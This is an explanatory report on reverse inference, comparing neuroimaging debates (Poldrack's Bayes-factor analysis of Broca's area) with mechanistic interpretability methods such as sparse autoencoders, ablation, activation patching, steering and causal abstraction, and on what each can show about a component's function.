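# Inferring function from activation when a neural network can be freely intervened on

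## What is reverse inference, and how does it arise in neural networks?

Reverse inference is reasoning from the activity of one part of a system to a conclusion about what the system is doing or what that part is for. The term comes from brain imaging, where researchers scan people during a task, see which regions become more active, and explain the activity by a mental process such as fear, reward or language. Psychologists and philosophers have debated, mainly since 2006, when such explanations should be believed.

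People who study artificial neural networks often reason in a similar way. They collect the inputs that most activate some part of a network, notice what those inputs have in common, and conclude that the part deals with that. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. It has a large advantage over brain imaging, because anyone with a copy of the network can delete or alter a part and run the same input again. How far that advantage removes the old difficulty depends on what a researcher wants to conclude from the activity.

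### Forward and reverse inference

Forward inference predicts activity from a known process or task. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, use mental imagery as an example. Suppose most studies in which people read concrete words, a task that evokes vivid images, have found raised activity in the precuneus, a region near the back of the brain. A researcher can then reasonably expect a new imagery task to activate the precuneus too. (Henson (2006) suggested the name "forward inference", though for a partly different kind of argument.) Reverse inference uses activity to infer the process behind it. For example, a researcher scans people during a task whose mental processes nobody has established, sees activity in the precuneus, and concludes that the people were forming images.

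In 2006, Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* made this habit a subject of dispute. It set out an argument that he kept finding in the discussion sections of imaging papers: in the present study, task A activated region Z; in other studies, region Z was active when process X was supposedly at work; so task A involves process X. For instance, one team compared rats during pup suckling with rats given cocaine. They found more activity during suckling in the striatum, a region that many studies link with reward, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

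The argument is deductively invalid because it affirms the consequent: if X is occurring, Z is active; Z is active; therefore X is occurring. Similarly, wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have left the sprinkler on. The argument would be valid if Z were active if and only if X occurred, but brain regions seldom meet that condition.

A 2011 opinion piece in the New York Times, "You Love Your iPhone, Literally", shows how weak a reverse inference can be. Its author, the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom, had scanned people while they heard their phones. He saw activity in the insular cortex, which he linked with love and compassion, and concluded that the subjects loved their phones. In a reply that more than forty scientists signed, Poldrack (2011), in *NYT Letter to the Editor*, pointed out that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies,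 and that in studies of decision making it is associated with negative emotions more often than positive ones. Even if love always activated the insula, insula activity would be weak evidence of love, because so many other mental states activate it too.

People easily confuse the reliability of the forward inference with that of the reverse one. Calzavarini and Cevolani quote the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni on this. Suppose a hard working-memory task activates a certain part of the prefrontal cortex 80% of the time. Someone with activity there does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing a working-memory task. If recognising faces, feeling pain and a dozen other things also activate the area about 80% of the time, its activity gives no reason to prefer any of them.

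### Poldrack's formula and the case of Broca's area

An invalid argument can still carry some evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how much. Write COG for "process X is occurring" and ACT for "region Z is active". Then

P(COG | ACT) = P(ACT | COG) × P(COG) ÷ [P(ACT | COG) × P(COG) + P(ACT | not COG) × P(not COG)]

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability that the process is occurring given the observed activity. P(COG) is the prior, the probability a researcher would have given the process before seeing the scan. It depends on the task, since language processing is more likely when people read than when they judge tones. P(ACT | COG) is the rate at which the region becomes active when the process occurs, which forward inference supplies. P(ACT | not COG) is the rate at which the region becomes active without the process, and papers that use reverse inference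 tend to omit it.

The same theorem is easier to use in terms of odds, where a probability p becomes p ÷ (1 − p):

posterior odds = prior odds × [P(ACT | COG) ÷ P(ACT | not COG)]

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor, the number by which the observation multiplies the odds. It also measures selectivity, which is how much more often a component is active when a given process or content is present than when it is absent. Poldrack defines selectivity slightly differently, comparing activity during the process with activity across all tasks, but the two measures rise and fall together for a given prior. If the two rates are equal, whether at 5% or 80%, the ratio is 1 and the activity provides no evidence about whether the process or content is present.

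Poldrack tried this out on the familiar pairing of language with Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. He marked out a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in Broca's area that had been active during language processing in an earlier study, then counted the comparisons that showed activity inside the cube.

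| | Active in the cube | Not active | Total | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 869 | 19.1% |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 | 8.5% |

Dividing 19.1% by 8.5% gives a Bayes factor of about 2.26, which Poldrack rounds to 2.3. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior odds are also 2.26 to 1, so the posterior is 0.69, the value in the original article. The rounded factor gives 0.70. Calzavarini and Cevolani give the posterior as 0.65 when they retell the case. This must be a slip, because reaching 0.65 from the same prior would take a Bayes factor of 1.86, and they report 2.3.

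By a convention that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. By this standard, activity in what textbooks treat as a language area is weak evidence of language. Even the posterior of 0.69 is generous, because it assumes a prior of one half. Researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task does not directly manipulate the process in question, and the prior should be lower in those cases. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity yields a posterior of only 0.20. Of the 365 comparisons in Poldrack's counts that found activity in the cube, 199 had nothing to do with language.

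The Bayes factor also depended on the size of the region. It rose to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres and fell to 1.7 when he widened it to 40 millimetres. Broca's area, as anatomists commonly draw it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so citing activation anywhere within it gives relatively weak evidence. All these figures are crude because the database sorted experiments under broad headings such as "language" or "attention" rather than by particular mental processes, and was biased in what it included.

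Poldrack saw two ways to strengthen a reverse inference: choosing a task that raises the prior, or looking at a more selective region. He thought experimenters could not control a region's selectivity, because it is a property of the brain. Researchers studying neural networks have more control over selectivity, because they can to some extent choose the units in which they describe the activity.

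### Engagement claims and function claims

In this report, an engagement claim is a claim that a certain process is occurring on a particular occasion, such as "these people were forming mental images." A function claim is a claim that a component has a certain job in the system, such as "the precuneus produces mental images."

Most of the imaging debate was about whether a mental process is engaged. Poldrack defines reverse inference as inferring the engagement of a process, and his formula gives the probability that the process is occurring. The rat and telephone examples also concern engagement. Claims about function were implicit in the debate, because a writer who infers love from activity in the insula has already assumed that the insula plays some role in love. Poldrack's lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from imaging data*, treat "What does area Z do?" as a separate question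 from which brain activity accompanies a given mental process.

Researchers have sometimes used reverse inference to conclude what a brain region does, which is normally a background assumption. Calzavarini and Cevolani recount a 2015 case in which Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger studied the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region activated by pain, conflict between responses, and many other things. Using NeuroSynth, an automated database of imaging results, they computed reverse inferences for pain and three rival groups of terms. Pain scored highest, and they concluded that the region "is selective for pain" and that pain processing was the best psychological description of its function. Yarkoni, who built the database, objected among other things that outscoring three rivals is weak evidence and that they had compared the wrong statistic. Even if Lieberman and Eisenberger had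 been right about the numbers, they would have shown only that activity in the region is a good sign that someone is in pain. The region might register how strong the pain is, turn attention towards it, or prepare a movement away from it.

The two kinds of claim need different evidence. An engagement claim needs only a reliable sign. For example, the lamp on an electric kettle glows whenever the water is heating and at no other time, so its selectivity is perfect and it reliably shows that the kettle is on. But the lamp plays no part in heating the water. Someone who inferred from its activity that it heats the water would be wrong, and no amount of further observation would correct the mistake. Unscrewing the lamp would correct it, because the water would still heat.

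Interpretability researchers mostly make function claims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, says that the field "aims to describe the function of different network components". Such a description can cover what causes a component to become active, what happens as a result, or, preferably, both. A record of activity provides evidence only about the causes. Researchers also make engagement claims, especially when they propose to monitor a running network by watching for a particular component to become active. Such a monitor is only as reliable as the earlier work that established what activity in that component indicates.

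### Neurons, attention heads and features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. Training fixes the numbers called weights, and the network uses them to compute other numbers, its activations, afresh for each input. Activations are the counterpart of the activity that a brain scanner measures, except that researchers can record every one of them exactly. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the hardware and arithmetic of these systems are well understood, but the purpose of individual weights and the procedure they jointly carry out are not. So people who can see every number in a network still have to infer what the numbers are for.

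*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, describes the usual parts. A neuron is a single unit in one of the network's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. One set of its weights determines which inputs make it active, and another determines what it adds to the vector when active. An attention head carries information from one token to another. Some of its weights determine which tokens it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them.

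Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In Poldrack's terms, its selectivity for any one of these is poor. A common explanation is that networks represent more things than they have neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. Researchers call a direction in the space of activations a feature when they treat it as a unit of meaning. A neuron is the special case in which the direction involves only that neuron.

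To find features, researchers train a second, auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations x of some layer as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is how active that feature is on the present input, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for the total amount of feature activity, so nearly all the f(x) are zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. The training finds features from activations alone, without using their effects on the network's output. They note that a feature could in theory reflect only structure in the training text and have no relevance to the network's function.

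The gain in selectivity can be very large. One of the features Bricken and colleagues studied is active on text in Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. By the arithmetic used for Broca's area, activity in this feature multiplies the odds of Arabic script by roughly 3,300, compared with 2.3 for Broca's area and language. Bricken and colleagues chose the feature because it was easy to analyse, and at its weakest levels of activity only a quarter of the tokens are Arabic. Still, the objection to the iPhone article has little force against a feature like this one, at least for inferring what kind of text is present, though the problem with the kettle lamp remains.

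Interpretability researchers commonly use three kinds of intervention to test what a network's activations cause. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. In both cases, researchers observe what changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the network's activations to push its output one way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, counts a feature as scientifically useful only if causal tests like these have backed up its interpretation.

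Much of the work nevertheless begins with activity. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that rank components by how strongly or how often they are active on a chosen kind of input. One team averaged each neuron's activation over texts in two contrasting styles and selected the neurons that were more active on one style as candidates for that style. Zhang and colleagues recommend such rankings as a first screening, but warn that the behaviour may not depend on a highly active component, since a later layer may cancel its contribution.

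### The network's legal feature

*Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's summary of work by Bricken and colleagues, lists legal language among the things that separate features represent. Suppose a researcher examines such a feature, finds contracts and court rulings among the inputs that activate it most, and writes, "This feature fires on legal text, so it is the network's legal feature." The researcher could mean several things by this.

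- Most of the text on which the feature is active is legal text. Counting settles this, provided that the count covers weak activity as well as strong.
- Most legal text makes the feature active. This is a separate matter. The Arabic feature was silent on several instances of the Arabic word for "the", and a different feature was active in exactly those places.
- The feature responds to law, as opposed to something that usually accompanies it, such as numbered clauses, very long sentences or capitalised terms like "the Licensee". To find out, one needs texts that have the one without the other.
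- When the feature is active, the network is at that moment processing the text as legal. This is an engagement claim, and a stronger one than the claim that legal text is present.
- Later layers make use of the feature. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that an outside observer can decode from a network's activations from information that the network's own later computations draw on. The first can exist without the second.
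- Removing or strengthening the feature changes what the network writes when the subject is law. This is causal relevance, the fact that changing a component changes the behaviour under study.
- The feature performs some particular operation, and that operation is its causal role. It might raise the probability of words like "hereinafter", or mark the passage as formal, or help an attention head find the party that an earlier clause named. Each of these would make the feature active on contracts, and ablating it might damage the network's legal prose in all three cases.
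- It is the only feature of its kind, and it belongs to the network. The little word "the" brings this in unnoticed. Bricken and colleagues found several features for Arabic script in a single dictionary, and they leave open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

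## What can ablation, patching and steering show that activations cannot?

Some of the things a researcher might mean by "the network's legal feature" concern its effects: later layers use it, or the network's legal prose depends on it. Recorded activations cannot settle these, because two components can have identical activations and different effects. Suppose that a unit u becomes active on legal text, that two later units a and b both copy it, and that the output y depends only on b:

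a = u, b = u, y = b

Units a and b are equally active on every input, and each predicts the output perfectly. Setting a to zero does not change the output, but setting b to zero removes the response to legal text. Like the kettle lamp, unit a predicts the output without affecting it. We can work this out on paper for a network of three equations, but in a large network a unit can affect the output along so many paths that changing the unit and observing the result is usually easier.

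Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, connect such experiments with interventionism, an account of causation in the philosophy of science. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. Once an experimenter sets the value of a, it no longer depends on u, so u cannot produce a misleading correlation between a and the output.

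### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that does not depend on the input, and leaves the rest of the network to run as usual. Write h(x) for the component's activation on input x. There are two common versions:

- zero ablation: h(x) → 0
- mean ablation: h(x) → m, where m is the component's average activation over a dataset

To ablate a feature from a sparse autoencoder, researchers subtract its term, f(x)d, from the layer's activations and compare the network's performance before and after. The difference measures how much that performance depends on what the feature contributes.

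The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, point out that clamping a unit to a value it hardly ever takes would probably damage performance badly. In image classifiers, they found that clamping units to their mean activation did more damage than clamping them to zero, although the mean sounds less disruptive. Perhaps these units were inactive on many inputs, so the later layers often received zero from them and rarely received the mean.

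### Activation patching

An ablation can show that the network needs a component without showing what information the component carried. Activation patching is more specific, because it leaves the component active and gives it the state it would have had on a different input. Millière and Buckner describe the procedure with a question about capitals:

1. Run the network on "The capital of France is", to which it answers "Paris", and save its activations.
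2. Run it on the altered prompt "The capital of Germany is", to which it answers "Berlin".
3. Run the German prompt again, but overwrite one component with its saved value: h(Germany) → h(France).

The effect of the patch is the change in the probability of the French answer on the German prompt:

effect = P("Paris" | Germany, patched) − P("Paris" | Germany)

If the effect is large, the component carries something that distinguishes France from Germany, and later layers use it. The two prompts share the same grammar and both call for a capital, so neither of these can explain the result. Researchers can repeat the third step for each component in turn to find which ones matter for the answer.

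They can also patch in the opposite direction, copying the German value into the French run. This tests whether the network can still answer "Paris" when that component is in its German state, whereas the version above tests whether the French state of one component is enough to bring back "Paris".

### Steering

Steering adds to the activations instead of replacing them:

h → h + c·w

Steering adds cw to h, where h is the vector of activations at some layer, w is a direction, and the number c sets the strength and sign of the change. It tests whether adding more of w changes the output as the interpretation of w predicts. For example, if w is thought to represent legal language, a researcher can add it while the network is writing a recipe and see whether the recipe acquires clauses and definitions. Ablating w on the same prompt would reveal nothing, because the feature was already inactive.

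*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a hard intervention as one that replaces the rule that computes a variable with a constant. Zero ablation is an example, and so is patching for any one pair of inputs. Steering keeps the rule and adds a vector, scaled by a coefficient c, to its result, so the new value still depends on the input. The researcher must choose c, and a large c can produce activations that no real text would.

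### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. The first rung is association, which concerns whether two things go together. The second is intervention, which concerns whether changing one changes the other. The third is counterfactual, which concerns whether the outcome of a past case would have been different if something else had been. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability in *Position*, with the rule that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

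Decoding sentiment is one example of association. Suppose a researcher collects activations from layer 12 of a language model on texts labelled as positive or negative, and trains a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe is right on 92% of new texts, the researcher can conclude that sentiment is decodable from layer 12. This does not establish that the model represents sentiment there, or that layer 12 computes it, because the later layers may not use the information the probe detects.

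Suppose the researcher takes the sentiment direction identified with the probe, adds it at layer 12 on several hundred neutral prompts, and finds that the continuations become more cheerful. The researcher has compared P(y | do(h := h + c·w)) with P(y), where y is the output and "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed. The result supports a claim about intervention, namely that adding this direction at this layer makes continuations more positive on prompts like these. It does not show that the direction is the model's mechanism for sentiment. Other directions might have the same effect, this one might also encode informality, and the effect might vanish on another kind of prompt. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about patching, which can show that changing a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that the behaviour needs that component.

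A counterfactual claim concerns one occasion, for example that a model's hostile reply to a particular customer would have been friendly if layer 12 had been in a different state. Pearl's method for evaluating such a claim has three steps: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable, and recompute the outcome with those conditions fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary patching only changes the variable and lacks the structural model that the other two steps require, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

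This objection seems too strict for claims about individual activations. A network's output follows from its input, its weights and any random numbers used in choosing words, and a researcher can keep all of these fixed while rerunning the conversation with one activation changed. The network then serves as its own structural model, and Geiger and colleagues treat networks as deterministic causal models. The objection is stronger against counterfactuals about concepts. "If the model had read the complaint as friendly" does not specify which activations would have been different, or how. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as open.

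They also checked how often published claims go beyond their evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as belonging to a higher rung than the method used to support them. The measure is rough because they inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely.

### Does selectivity predict causal importance?

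If very selective components were always causally important, recording activity would be a good substitute for intervening. Morcos and colleagues tested this in 2018 on three image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger ones (ImageNet). They gave each unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activity on the class of image that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average activity on all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, one that is three times as active on its favourite class scores 0.5, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became at classifying.

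A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the damage caused by ablating it. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through highly selective units, or through the inputs that activate them most, "may be misleading".

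Later that year Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy on each class. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, one unit was most active on beds. Ablating it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Morcos and colleagues had looked only at overall accuracy. Because this is an average over all the classes, a loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers it by about 0.06 points.

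Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much removing it damages the network overall, but they found that removing more selective units caused larger losses in the class that suffered most. Some of that loss could be chance, since with 365 classes one is bound to do badly after almost any change. But chance would not explain why the losses matched the pictures that activated the unit. One unit, for example, was most active on waterfalls. Removing it either halved the network's accuracy on waterfalls or lowered it by 50 points (the wording allows either), and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

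Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, carried this further with a larger classifier. They labelled each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by comparing where in an image the unit was active with where a separate program had found objects such as trees or aeroplanes. Independently of the labels, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a given scene. The four that mattered most for ski resorts were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees.

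| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Bau and colleagues ranked the units on the training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate ones, so they were not just picking out lucky cases. Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average. This is good evidence that some units with a readable pattern of activity have a function that matches it. It does not show that a randomly chosen readable unit would, because the experiment started from units already known to matter.

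Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates pictures. A unit in it may be active exactly where a lampshade appears, but it cannot be detecting the lampshade, because it becomes active before the picture exists. The match between activity and lampshades is not enough to distinguish this network from a classifier. Interventions showed what such units contributed. When the researchers switched off 20 units associated with trees in a generator of church scenes, more than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, in a style that suited the location, but did not put doors in the sky.

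More recently, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle compared selective units with selective regions of the brain in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words in vision models trained without labels. Disabling the units for each category produced a different recognition deficit, which supports Zhou and Bau against the broader warning of Morcos and colleagues.

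Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Dipani and Ratan Murty, alongside Morcos and colleagues, as evidence that selectivity predicts task importance poorly. But in a conference abstract from the same year, *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty used lesion tests to ask whether category-selective units were needed to predict activity in the matching regions of the human brain. They identified these units in 35 models with a standard brain-imaging test, and found them neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. This does not show whether the models need the units for their own tasks. It does show that model units and brain regions with the same label can respond differently. The human "face area" responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, and the models' face units did not reproduce this.

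Together, these experiments suggest that a selective unit often matters for something related to what activates it. Whether it appears to matter depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. A small effect from ablation may also mean that other components made up for the loss.

### A test where the true features were known

With most networks nobody knows the true features, so a failed causal test can mean that the feature was misidentified or that the test was bad. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, removed this uncertainty by building a toy network with features of his own design. Its input x is a list of 32 numbers, each saying how strongly one artificial feature is present. The network must compress them into 8 numbers, h, and then reconstruct the list:

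h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each column of W is the true direction of one feature. After training, the network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10.

Bal trained sparse autoencoders on h, each with a dictionary of 128 learned features, and paired every true feature with the learned one whose direction was closest. Closeness here is cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. By the usual standard, a similarity of at least 0.90 counts as a successful recovery. He then tested each pair by presenting the true feature alone, ablating its learned partner, and calculating

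ablation specificity = drop in the target feature's output ÷ average absolute change in the other outputs

A value near 1 means the ablation affected its target no more than it affected everything else. Bal compared a good autoencoder, which allowed 4 learned features to be active at a time, with a deliberately poor one that allowed 13. He later repeated the audit with software settings that made the results exactly reproducible but also produced slightly different trained networks.

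| | Good autoencoder | Poor autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Median ablation specificity, first audit | 168.8 | 0.0 |
| Median ablation specificity, repeat | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| True features recovered, repeat | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but partner never active, repeat | 2 | 3 |

The two medians for the poor autoencoder are hard to compare because the first covers every pair and the second covers only pairs that passed the 0.90 standard. In the first audit, 17 of its 22 learned partners were never active when the true feature was present, so there was nothing to ablate. In the abstract, Bal describes this 77% as a share of the features that had passed the standard, but according to the body of the paper, only one of the 17 had passed. The repeat is a fairer measure of how often a successful match is causally inert, which was 2 cases in 22 for the good autoencoder and 3 in 18 for the poor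 one.

The two inert cases in the good autoencoder had similarity above 0.999. To save space, the toy network had represented some pairs of features as opposite directions along the same line. The autoencoder learned one feature for each such line, and because its activations cannot be negative, that feature responded to only one member of the pair. Its direction still matched both, since the usual similarity measure ignores sign.

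Ignoring the sign had also caused an error in Bal's first steering test. The program always pushed the learned feature in the positive direction. In a small test case where the best match pointed the opposite way, this drove the output below zero and ReLU set it to zero. The measured effect was therefore exactly 0.0, which wrongly suggested that the direction had no influence. With the correct sign, the effect was positive.

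With the error fixed, steering showed an effect in pairs where ablation showed none. One learned feature was never active for its true partner, so ablating it did nothing, but pushing it in the negative direction raised that partner's output with a specificity of 310. Across all five such pairs in the two autoencoders, the ablation effect was zero and the steering specificity was between 143 and 310. A monitor based on these learned features would miss their partners, though someone could still use the same directions to control them. But the autoencoder never produces negative activations on its own, so the steering results don't show that the directions have this effect in normal operation.

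Bal concludes that only an intervention can separate a correct direction from a working feature. His own results suggest that observation is enough for the inert cases, since he could identify every one by checking whether the learned feature was ever active when the true one was present. He needed interventions to find out how specific the active features were and to show that the inactive ones could still steer the network.

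These numbers come from small networks and few training runs, and they probably overstate how well the method works. Bal also tried the audit on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using 83 concepts for which he had written example sentences. He had to estimate the true directions, and he lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only 7 concepts passed, one of them with a match that was never active. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, so ablating a typical match affected the intended concept only slightly more than the others.

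### The case for exact testing

Geiger and colleagues are more hopeful about what interventions can establish. They argue that researchers can measure and manipulate a neural network's smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", and so can subject claims about its structure to the strictest attempts at falsification. Researchers who study brains, economies or the weather measure a few variables imprecisely and can seldom change one without disturbing others. In a neural network, an experimenter can set one neuron to a chosen value without changing any weights, and repeat the run on the same input as often as necessary. Unlike a brain lesion, this doesn't damage neighbouring tissue, and there is no variation between subjects to average out.

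A claim about the network has to predict the results of interventions to make use of this precision. Geiger and colleagues propose stating the claim as a causal model, a simple algorithm whose variables correspond to specified parts of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. Their main test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the patched network's output.

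Suppose a network adds three numbers, x + y + z, and a researcher claims that component H holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the state of H, which should represent 9, then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) with that state patched in. If the claim is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. If H holds only the first number, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If H plays no part, it will still be 6. Ablating H might damage the network's arithmetic under either of the first two hypotheses, whereas this patch distinguishes between them.

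If the network's output differs from the algorithm's prediction, the claim as stated is refuted, without a prior or a Bayes factor. If a claim is only roughly true, researchers can report the share of interchange interventions on which the algorithm and the network agree. This is much stronger evidence than Poldrack had for Broca's area, where he could only estimate how far activity should shift his confidence.

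A correct prediction of the patched output is weaker evidence than an incorrect one, because different claims can predict the same output. If the saved run had used (4, 2, 6), the patched output would have been 9 whether the component held the sum or only the first number. A false claim can pass many tests because nobody chose the inputs that would have refuted it, and more than one algorithm may match the network on every patch tried so far.

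Researchers can specify activations precisely and still describe them too vaguely to test. One patch could refute "H holds the sum of the first two numbers", but "This is the network's legal feature" does not predict the output of any patch until someone specifies what the feature contributes, to which later computation, and on which texts.

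## Does a successful intervention show what a component does?

If a researcher ablates the supposed legal feature and the network writes worse contracts, the feature is causally relevant. The researcher would usually also like to draw a conclusion about its causal role, such as that it marks passages as formal. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role because the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. For example, pulling a fuse silences a car radio even though the fuse doesn't produce the sound.

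Inferring a component's role from the effect of an intervention has the same form as the reverse inferences that Poldrack criticised. The argument is that if the feature marks passages as formal, ablating it will damage legal prose, and ablating it does damage legal prose, so the feature marks passages as formal. This also affirms the consequent, though the evidence is an experimental result instead of a brain scan. How much the result supports the conclusion depends on what else could have produced it.

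### Other components respond to the change

An ablation changes the input to every later component that depends on the ablated one. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the component with the response of everything after it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, separated the two for attention heads. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. If nothing later responded, ablating the head would lower the logit by about that amount. They define

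self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, in models of several families and sizes. Many heads in later layers had direct effects clearly larger than the loss from ablating them, because the rest of the model compensated for the missing output. This compensation was seldom complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a head was doing little.

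McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had already found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables units at random and so might encourage a network to develop backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in one task to two heads that normally work against copying. These heads had less copying to counteract after the ablation of three heads that copy a name into the answer.

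Some of the compensation does not come from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

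Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% rescaling would be enough to produce the self-repair in the earlier example, even if no other component compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

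The amount of rescaling depends on what replaces the head's output. Hu and colleagues examined one head in the small model Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. Zero ablation raised S/S′ above 1 on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75%, and a replacement from unrelated text on 90.66%. For another head, zero ablation sometimes increased the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. They cite a 2024 study by Zhang and Nanda on a similar problem with activation patching, whose results can vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and measures the output.

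A large effect can mislead too. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Otchy and colleagues (2015) in which suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupted their song at once, but the song recovered after permanent lesions. Their explanation is that sudden silencing disturbs healthy circuits downstream, so the disruption does not show what the silenced region itself does. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* cites the same work in discussing the nucleus interface, which supplies input to the song system, and says the disturbance lasts hours to days in adults. *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables* describes lesions to the nucleus interface as having minimal effect on adult song.

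Recovery is ambiguous because another region may have taken over the function. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion methods, gives an example from eye movements in primates. Permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes only a temporary deficit, but damage to both causes a lasting one. Either structure can apparently support the eye movements without the other, and a lesion of only one would not have revealed this.

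In the usual interpretability experiment, the network's weights stay fixed, so it cannot recover, and every ablation is more like the sudden silencing than the lesion. The other components keep their weights but may stop working normally, because the ablation can give them inputs they never received in training. A researcher could train the network further without the component, but this would change the network they wanted to explain.

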